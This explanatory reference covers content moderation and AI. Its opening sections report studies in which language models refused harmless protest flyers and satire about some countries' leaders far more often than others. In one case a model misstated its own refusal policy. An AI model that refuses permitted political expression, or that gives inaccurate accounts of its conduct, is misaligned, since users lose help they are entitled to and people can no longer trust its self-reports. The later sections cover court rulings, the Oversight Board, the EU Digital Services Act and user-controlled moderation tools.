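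The requests were about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% of requests about the second. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 45% for China. The table shows eight of the ten models.

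| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

"Twice as likely" is an average that describes few of the models. Three of the eight showed little or no difference, and Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the comparison covers only ten places. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 27.

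Speech laws don't explain the pattern of refusals very well either. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, though Turkey is in the restrictive group. The models may have learned which subjects people treat as sensitive, and those subjects only partly overlap with what is illegal.

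The Board worries that someone planning a protest in Brisbane against the Chinese government would get less help than someone protesting against a democratic one. But its flyer prompt began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the country being criticised, and never mentioned Australia. When that country was Thailand, a model could reasonably treat the flyer as meant for use in Bangkok, where people could be jailed for handing it out. A prompt about a protest in Brisbane would test the Board's claim directly. The limericks avoid this problem because they involve no protest, but the models generally refused them less often than the flyers.

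The difference between flyers and limericks fits the results of experiments by Liu and colleagues that changed one feature of a request at a time. Models developed in China refused requests about China more often than the same requests about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Research on Chinese social media had similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

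The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether to support a government. The models refused 41% of these requests for both groups of countries. The Board counted an answer as a refusal if it weighed both sides equally without choosing one, though many people would consider that a good answer. When models did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries than in the permissive ones. They mentioned risk in their reasoning for 57% of those answers, compared with 12% for the permissive countries. Many of the answers were therefore warnings about safety more than praise for the government.

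Meta funds the Board through a trust run by separate trustees, and the Board says the company had no role in the research. The results are unfavorable to Meta, whose Llama model had one of the larger gaps. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the Board wants to extend its work to AI companies, none of which has publicly shown interest. The Board therefore has its own interest in the outcome, since a report that finds a problem in their models helps it argue for that expansion.

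### Why developers are cautious

The companies haven't publicly explained these results. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press got no immediate replies. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond. The models' own explanations are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 said it couldn't make protest materials about any political figure "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

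Still, developers have understandable reasons for caution, one of which is the law. China requires providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and many companies elsewhere tell users to obey local laws. A company may also face penalties for what its model writes but seldom for what it refuses to write, so it has an incentive to refuse too much. Legal caution makes sense for a service offered in China, but it is a poor reason to refuse a user in Australia, where the flyer is legal.

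Misuse is another concern, because an assistant can write thousands of attack flyers as easily as one, and the developer can't tell whether a protester or a propaganda office is asking. This concern applies equally to flyers against Trump and flyers against Xi Jinping, so it can't justify writing one and refusing the other.

Developers also want to avoid taking sides. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically "even-handed", and Osmonbekov reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of this. Declining to say whether a president has done a good job fits that aim, but writing flyers against some leaders and not others doesn't.

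Concern for the user's safety justifies some difference between countries, because the same flyer is more dangerous in Bangkok than in London. A model could warn the user and then write the flyer, which would leave the decision to the person taking the risk. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested six models with questions about restricted books and found that they refused only 0.07% of requests and more often added warnings.

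The Board couldn't determine whether any government had asked for the refusals. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. The Board later sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK, asking about their contacts with AI companies. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that none supplied the information. Many said they had no such records or no relevant policy, while London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding records. These answers are consistent with either no government pressure or pressure that left no public record.

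### Newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in the two studies. Later measurements used different questions, so they don't show whether refusals are becoming more or less common.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) tested open-weight models on international conflicts and found full refusal rates from 0% to 22%. OpenAI's larger open model refused 21.1% of the time and its smaller one 0.7%.

### From refusals to public debate

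A refusal rate doesn't measure how much speech a model prevents. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a flyer and the model refuses 340 of them. If 200 succeed by rewording the request, 100 use another assistant or write the flyer themselves, and 40 give up, the refusals prevent 4% of the flyers. A model that refuses 140 of the 1,000 prevents 7% if half of those it refuses give up.

Users can often get around a refusal easily. In the Board's test, a user whom Claude Sonnet 4 had turned away could have gone to Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4 Fast, which refused none of these requests. Liu and colleagues also found that the strictest models weren't the hardest to circumvent. But they cite Roberts (2018), whose work on Chinese censorship showed that making information harder to get deters many people, even when determined users can still find it.

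Switching to another model is harder for someone whose employer or software supplier has chosen the model. Users are also less likely to switch when they don't notice that anything is missing. Someone who receives a bland summary may assume it covers everything important.

The answers models give may affect public debate more than their refusals do. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked models the same political questions in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed the side the model supported in 4.2% of pairs for closed models and 16.9% for open-weight ones. People who already disagree may therefore get answers that confirm their views.

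The language of a question also affects the answer, which the Board didn't test. In a Nature study that Osmonbekov summarises, Hannah Waight and her colleagues asked models about China in Chinese and in English. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's 84%. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that the researchers have since compared GPT-5.5's answers in English and local languages across 38 countries. They argue that state control of the media affects the text from which models learn, even if no government intends this. Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but someone who reads only the Chinese answer can't tell that the English one is different.

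## Who should decide: companies, regulators, human rights bodies or users

When a company trains its assistant to refuse to make a protest flyer, or deletes one from its social network, it decides what its own product will contain. Companies say this decision should stay with them. The main alternatives are to hold them to international human rights standards, regulate how they decide, or give users and communities more say.

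### Companies as editors

The argument for letting companies decide is that selecting other people's words is a form of speech. A newspaper editor chooses which letters to print, and most people would object if the government chose them instead. Companies can also make different choices, so a family forum can ban swearing while a football forum allows it.

Two American states challenged this view in 2021. Texas officials thought the large platforms were silencing conservatives, so the state barred them from removing, demoting or labeling posts because of their viewpoint. Florida's law, among other things, barred platforms from demoting posts about political candidates. Two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube sued. One federal appeals court kept Florida's law on hold, while another sided with Texas and reasoned that moderation isn't speech.

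In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), all nine US Supreme Court justices agreed to set aside both lower-court rulings without deciding whether either law is constitutional. The trade associations had challenged each law as a whole. To win, they must show that its unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The lower courts had looked almost entirely at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and hadn't considered how the laws would affect direct messages, Gmail or Uber.

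Five justices went on to say that Facebook and YouTube make editorial choices when they use their own rules to decide what those main feeds contain. The First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, covers these choices even though the platforms accept nearly everything, just as it lets the organisers of a parade exclude a single group. A state can't overrule the platforms' choices to get a better balance of opinions. Texas's lawyer had told the Court that a platform could remove all posts about Al-Qaeda, but not only those in favour of it.

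Justice Thomas objected that this explanation was unnecessary to the decision. The explanation isn't a final ruling on either law, but it matters in the continuing cases. CCIA (2025), one of the two trade associations, argues in its new complaint against Texas that the law is invalid as a whole because it principally regulates main feeds. *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (Masnick, 2026), a commentary critical of the law, reports that the judge in the Florida case found the feeds of six platforms protected but refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial.

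The Supreme Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that only gives users more of what they have clicked on. Justice Barrett wrote that if people decide which messages to exclude and use software to find them, the choice is still theirs. But she was less sure about a platform whose owners tell an LLM to remove "hateful" content and let it work out what that means.

Guard models have made her question a practical one. A company that gives a model 3,000 words of policy has made some choices itself, but one that types "remove hate" has left most of them to whoever trained the model. Masnick reports that the Florida judge held that a mixture of human and AI decisions is still protected, because people adopt the standards and these at least influence the feed. That doesn't settle whether a company with no standards of its own is protected, so American platforms have a legal as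 well as a practical reason to write their policies down.

*Moody* concerns whether an American government may overrule Facebook's moderation decisions. The ruling is not evidence that Facebook decides well, because the First Amendment also protects an editor's unfair choices.

### Two billion users and the cost of leaving

The comparison with a newspaper is weakest on size. Facebook and YouTube each have over two billion users, and leaving a social network is harder than buying a different paper. If 200 parents use Facebook to organise school events, they might all prefer a network with other rules but stay because the first to move would find nobody there to talk to. Their presence on Facebook isn't good evidence that they accept its rules.

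The Court answered that people made a similar complaint about powerful newspapers in the 1970s, and it still refused to let Florida force papers to print politicians' replies. Governments can use other tools, such as competition law. This is a good reply to a state that wants to choose the balance of opinions, but it isn't an argument against a law that would make it easier to leave a platform, for example by letting people take their contacts with them.

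States can sometimes require private hosts to allow other people's speech. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites a case in which the Supreme Court let a state require a shopping centre to admit students with pamphlets, because the shopping centre wasn't expressing anything of its own. A court might take the same view of a direct messaging service, so companies' editorial rights may be narrower there than in a feed.

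Some of the people who write and enforce platforms' rules also doubt that companies should set norms for everyone. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held six workshops in summer 2022 with 33 moderation professionals from companies, universities and non-profits. Susan Benesch, who runs the non-profit Dangerous Speech Project, said that moderation at this scale imposes the ideas of "over-educated cultural elites from a few countries" on most of the world. A Washington Post journalist pointed out that people in the United States write most of the policies, although most users live elsewhere.

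Sarah Gilbert, a researcher and volunteer moderator, gave the example of a crude word that is unacceptable in the United States but normal in Australia. No single rule handles it well, because removing the word imposes an American norm on Australians, while leaving it means many readers will see a misogynistic insult. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that anything that reduced harm at Facebook also reduced engagement, which everyone at the company was trying to raise.

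These doubts carry weight because they come from insiders. But Blackwell recruited partly among people she knew, and most of the participants were Western, white and highly educated, so the workshops don't show what the rest of the world would prefer. Benesch called the problem a dilemma because users sometimes have terrible ideas too, and she didn't propose leaving everything to local opinion. One Meta product manager suggested the more modest aim of a process that people respect even if they don't agree with every decision.

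### The Article 19 test, applied to one removal

Human rights law appeals to people who want a standard that wasn't set by companies in California. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a treaty with 173 member countries. As Gomez and colleagues explain, its Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information of all kinds across borders. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Lawyers divide this into three requirements: legality, a legitimate aim and necessity.

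The treaty was written for governments, so anyone who applies it to a platform has to adapt it. The platform's rules take the place of the law and should be clear enough for people to know in advance what they may post.

Under its old ban on praising Hamas, Meta could remove a Gazan's post praising a local official for repairing a road. It is doubtful that this removal meets the test's legality requirement, because Meta published the rule but not its full list of banned groups, and few people would guess that "praise" includes thanks for a road. The aim is legitimate, because Meta wants to keep armed groups from gaining support for violence. But the removal isn't necessary, because it does little or nothing to prevent violence, and a narrower rule against glorifying attacks would serve the aim just as well. Under the same test, Meta could remove a post that celebrates the killing of civilians.

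The test's result is much less certain for "Gay people are mentally ill," which Meta has allowed since January 2025. A ban could be clear, and protecting other people's rights is a legitimate aim. Whether a ban is necessary depends on how much harm such posts do, whether a milder measure such as a warning would be enough, and how much weight the speaker's freedom deserves. People who disagree about the original rule will probably disagree about these questions too. The reference to "morals" is another weakness, since a government could use it to defend a dress code for women.

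Supporters can reply that the test still improves the argument, because whoever wants to restrict speech has to justify doing so. Meta would have to explain why it deleted a post instead of labelling it or showing it to fewer people. The test also easily rules out some real removals, such as the deletion of a picture of a dead father and daughter under a nudity rule, though both were fully clothed.

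### The Oversight Board and its limits

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to apply these standards to a platform. Since 2020, users who have lost an appeal at Meta have been able to ask the Board for a review, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's recommendations about rules and systems are not binding, but Meta has to respond to them publicly.

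The Oversight Board has no binding power over most of what matters about a classifier. It can order Meta to restore a post, but not to change the threshold that led to the post's removal. Meta also didn't need the Board's consent to rewrite its hate speech policy in 2025.

The Board also decides very few cases. Chala's analysis of its work covered 147 decisions. If Meta removed only a million posts and accounts a day, it would remove that many in less than 13 seconds. A ruling can influence other cases only if Meta applies it to them.

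The Board's advice has sometimes had more effect than its rulings. Its call for a study of Arabic and Hebrew moderation led Meta to change its rules and how it reviews Arabic posts. But when Meta dropped one of the study's recommendations, neither the Board nor anyone else could make it reconsider.

The obvious reason to doubt the Board's independence is that Meta funds it. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back, so it can't easily punish the Board for a particular ruling, but it can decide whether to keep funding it. That gives the Board a reason to be careful about how often it embarrasses Meta, even if no one there ever thinks of it that way.

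In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board announced on 1 October that it would write guidance on LLMs for the whole industry. The Board sees benefits in the new systems, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, and less harm to reviewers from disturbing material. It also raises concerns about bias, invented output, trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and how the systems will behave in a crisis. It has asked the public how platforms should test these systems and when they should pass a case to a person.

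CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, answered with examples of content a model might miss. One is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, captioned with the number six million and a juice box emoji ("juice" sounds like "Jews"). CyberWell also asks that accounts with large followings face the same enforcement as everyone else.

The project will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's LLM system. This should give the Oversight Board better information than outsiders have about the claim of 13 percent fewer mistakes. But if the evidence stays confidential, readers will have to trust the Board's account of it. The Board has called on Meta to release data that would let people assess the system accurately.

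### Reasons and appeals under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act mostly regulates the moderation process and lets platforms write their own rules. When a platform removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account, it must tell the user why and whether it used automation. The user can then appeal to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise these appeals, and software can't decide them alone, which limits how far Meta can replace people with AI in Europe. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body or to court. People who reported a post that stayed up can appeal in the same way.

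*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) also mentions the right to challenge reduced visibility, which is important for users who suspect a shadowban. Platforms outside Europe can deny that they hid a post.

Florida and Texas also wanted platforms to explain removals. One appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be an undue burden, while the other thought platforms could expand their existing appeals process. The Supreme Court left the question open. Europe's experience suggests that short, standardised explanations are feasible, since platforms record billions of decisions there every six months, but Florida asked for more, including a "thorough rationale" within seven days.

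Several sets of figures now show how often users win. The European Commission counts 165 million appeals to platforms over two years. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (Maynard) adds up the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025. Courthouse News covers outside appeals, summarising the first report of Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites a test by HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse.

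| Type of appeal | Period | Number decided | Share won by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| To platforms (European Commission) | Two years | 165 million | About 30% |
| To very large platforms (Maynard) | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39%, including partial wins |
| To Appeals Centre Europe (Courthouse News) | November 2024 to August 2025 | Over 1,500 | More than 75% |
| HateAid's complaints to platforms (Arimont) | 2025 | Not given | 7.2% |

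None of these percentages is an error rate, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 10,000 posts. If 1,000 users appeal and 400 of them rightly win, the platform reverses 40% of the decisions it reviews, but 9,600 posts stay wrongly removed. Maynard's total also relies on the platforms' own reports, and a few companies account for most of the cases.

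The Appeals Centre's figure is high partly because it rules for the user when a platform fails to supply the disputed post. According to Dawn, the Centre complains that platforms, especially YouTube, often refuse to cooperate. Rulings by these outside bodies aren't binding, so platforms can also ignore them. Even so, Courthouse News reports that the Centre received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, up from nearly 10,000 in its first ten months. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six platforms that the Centre covers: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. The Centre started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, which Meta funded.

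HateAid's result is much lower than the others and probably measures something different. HateAid wanted abuse removed, while many of the other appeals came from people who wanted their own posts or accounts back. Its success rate fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. Even after it used every available remedy, platforms removed only 57% of the content it reported as illegal. Platforms may have disagreed that some of it was illegal, and one organisation's cases aren't a random sample. But if the pattern is general, the law is more effective at helping people recover their posts than at helping people get abuse against them removed.

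### When governments put pressure on platforms

A government that can make platforms explain themselves may also be able to make them remove its critics. The threshold formula from the start of this reference shows how even a well-meant law can encourage over-moderation. A platform that considers missed violations and wrongful removals equally costly has a threshold of 50%. If a new fine triples the cost of a missed violation, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If appeals then double the cost of a wrongful removal, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. A right to appeal can therefore offset part of the fine's effect, even for users who never appeal.

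American politicians have attacked the Digital Services Act as censorship. The Commission keeps replying that it is "not a censorship tool", and Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge* presents the 50 million reversals as evidence. They support the Commission only partly, because most decisions recorded under the Act apply the platforms' own terms. The reversals mainly show that companies make many mistakes and now have to correct some of them. They can't show whether officials pressure companies in private.

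That is hard to establish in the United States too. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to censor posts. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that they had no standing to seek a court order, so it did not decide when persuasion becomes unlawful pressure.

State governments have demanded both less moderation and more. Texas, which barred platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, also ordered them to keep minors from seeing "harmful" material, such as posts that glorify eating disorders. MediaPost's *Court Blocks Texas 'Harmful Content' Curbs, Upholds Ad-Targeting's* (2026) reports that an appeals court kept the filtering requirement on hold in July. According to Mealey's (2026), the court found that the duty to monitor and filter conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that limits websites'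 liability for what users post.

Elsewhere, a deadline can determine how platforms moderate. Gomez and colleagues describe an order by Brazil's electoral court that gave platforms one hour to remove content during the second round of the 2022 presidential election. The court had reason to hurry, because a false claim about voting can do harm within hours. But one hour leaves little time to check whether a claim is false, so a cautious platform will let software remove anything similar.

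Public regulation is easiest to defend when it requires platforms to follow their own rules, explain their decisions and hear appeals. A government that also tells platforms which opinions to restrict needs a much stronger justification, and courts need the power to reject its demands.

### How Bluesky's labels work

Bluesky, which lets outsiders build parts of its service, offers a different answer. Anyone can set up a labelling service, and users decide which ones to follow. The process works like this:

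1. The operator publishes a list of labels, such as "spider" or "hostile slur", and explains what each one means.
2. The service finds posts to label, either from users' reports or by running a classifier on public posts. It then publishes a signed record that names the post, the label and the service. The post itself doesn't change.
3. A user subscribes to the service and chooses, for each label, whether to hide such posts, put a warning over them or show them normally.
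4. When she opens the app, it fetches the labels from her chosen services along with the posts, and applies her settings.

Suppose two services review the post "Three of us dykes in one small car, and nobody brought a map." One labels every slur, while the other is run by lesbian volunteers who label only slurs they consider hostile.

| User's choice | What happens to the post |
|---|---|
| Follows the first service and hides slurs | She doesn't see it |
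| Follows the first service and asks for warnings | She sees it after a click |
| Follows the second service and hides hostile slurs | She sees it |
| Follows neither | Bluesky's own settings apply |

The writer's post stays up, and nobody has to find one rule for all readers. Communities can also apply knowledge that a general classifier lacks, and may catch some of the posts that Bluesky's own cautious system misses.

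But Bluesky still sets the minimum level of moderation in its official app, where its own labelling service is always on and the company can take down posts and accounts for everyone. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, add that users of Bluesky and Mastodon, a similar network of independently run sites, mostly choose from categories and thresholds that someone else has defined. Labels can also be unfair. If a service labels an account "bigot", all its subscribers may see the accusation, and the accused person can appeal only to the people who made it.

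### Personal filters

Personal moderation goes further by letting each user say what she wants to avoid. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes the distressing part of a post and leaves the rest. A person recovering from binge eating can describe the problem in ordinary words, and the extension blurs or repaints the food in a photograph but keeps the friends around the table. In two user studies, the extension increased people's sense of safety and control. No company policy could provide this, because no sensible rule would prohibit pictures of dinner.

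In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech what filters they would want on Instagram. The activists answered three rounds of surveys, saw how the group had rated each option, and divided a fixed number of points among the features. They most wanted control over conversations, such as comments, and over algorithmic feeds. In comments, where they knew what kind of abuse to expect, they more often wanted to enter words or topics themselves. For algorithmic feeds, they preferred tools that needed little setup. Everywhere, they wanted to be able to see what the filter had hidden and restore it.

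Support for personal moderation tools extends beyond activists. Luther and colleagues cite a survey of 984 American adults by Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in which people preferred using these tools to having the platform decide what to do about posts that violate norms.

### What the target can't filter

A personal filter doesn't change what other people see. Suppose someone posts a woman's photograph with a false claim that she abuses children, and 10,000 people would normally see it. If 4% of them follow a service that hides the post, 9,600 still see it. Her own filter may make things worse, because she won't know why strangers have started shouting at her. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh point out that people who block their harassers can no longer watch for threats.

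Whether a user's own filter is enough depends on how the post does harm. If a comedian reads fifty insults under every video and is thinking of giving up, a filter that hides them from her solves much of her problem, but it doesn't help if the insults persuade her audience to despise her. Filters also give targets work that their attackers don't have, and a platform that offers filters instead of moderation saves money by passing that work to the people under attack.

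Defaults also limit how much users decide. If 95 of every 100 users never changed their settings, the company would decide what those 95 see, much as if they had no choice. The company can also decide which services appear first in a menu, and most people may pick one of the first two or three. It can't remove the default, because a new user has to see something.

Still, people can change a default, unlike a fixed rule. The five who change their settings get what they want without persuading the other 95, and other services can demonstrate a different standard. A platform could also publish how many people keep each default and test whether they understand it. The company can hardly claim people chose a default if most of them don't know the setting exists.

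### Sharing control of a classifier

Communities could also share a classifier instead of buying a company's. Hartmann and colleagues proposed one that no single company controls, but nobody has found lasting funding for it. Besides publishing the weights, the members would have to agree on definitions, choose annotators, decide when to release a new version and hear complaints from people the classifier flags. Small forums could then use a tool they can inspect without hiring anyone to build it.

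However, a shared classifier would create a new majority. Suppose twenty organisations vote on whether the word "dyke" should count as abuse, and the two that represent lesbians lose. They would get a clearer explanation than Perspective gave them, but the same result. Predicting the votes of a chosen jury would raise the same question of who chooses the jury. If many sites adopted the classifier, they would share its mistakes.

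Open weights would let the two organisations on the losing side copy the classifier, retrain it on their own labels and publish their version for other sites to use. That takes money and skill, so the project would have to set aside some of both for groups that disagree with it. Otherwise, only the members with enough resources of their own, who least need an alternative, could build one.

### Does everyone need the same rule?

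People who disagree deeply about morals don't need to agree on every post. An Australian community can treat Gilbert's crude word as normal while an American one forbids it. Communities can also differ on swearing, irreverent jokes about religion and much else that mainly bothers the people who read it. Separate communities and personal filters could avoid the conflict that a single global rule creates over this material.

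A shared rule is necessary when a person can't avoid the harm by looking away. An image of child sexual abuse harms the child no matter who views it. The same is true of intimate pictures posted without consent, credible threats, and a home address published with a call to attack whoever lives there. Supporters of personal moderation accept this. Luther and colleagues say that some content should be removed for everyone, and Rashed and Jahanbakhsh designed their tool only for lawful posts.

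Most of the speech that people fight about falls between these. A gay teenager can hide every post that says gay people are mentally ill, but he can't hide them from his classmates. If such posts make his classmates treat him worse, he has a claim to a rule that covers what they see too. The people who write the posts also have a claim to be heard by those who want to listen. The strength of the teenager's claim depends partly on evidence about how the posts affect their readers, which the available surveys of Meta's users don't provide.

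Platforms have options between removing such a post and treating it like any other. They could leave it on the writer's page, where people who want it can find it, but not recommend it to strangers. Fewer classmates would see it, and the opinion would still be allowed. Someone would still have to decide which posts to handle this way, and users who never chose that person would have to live with the decision.
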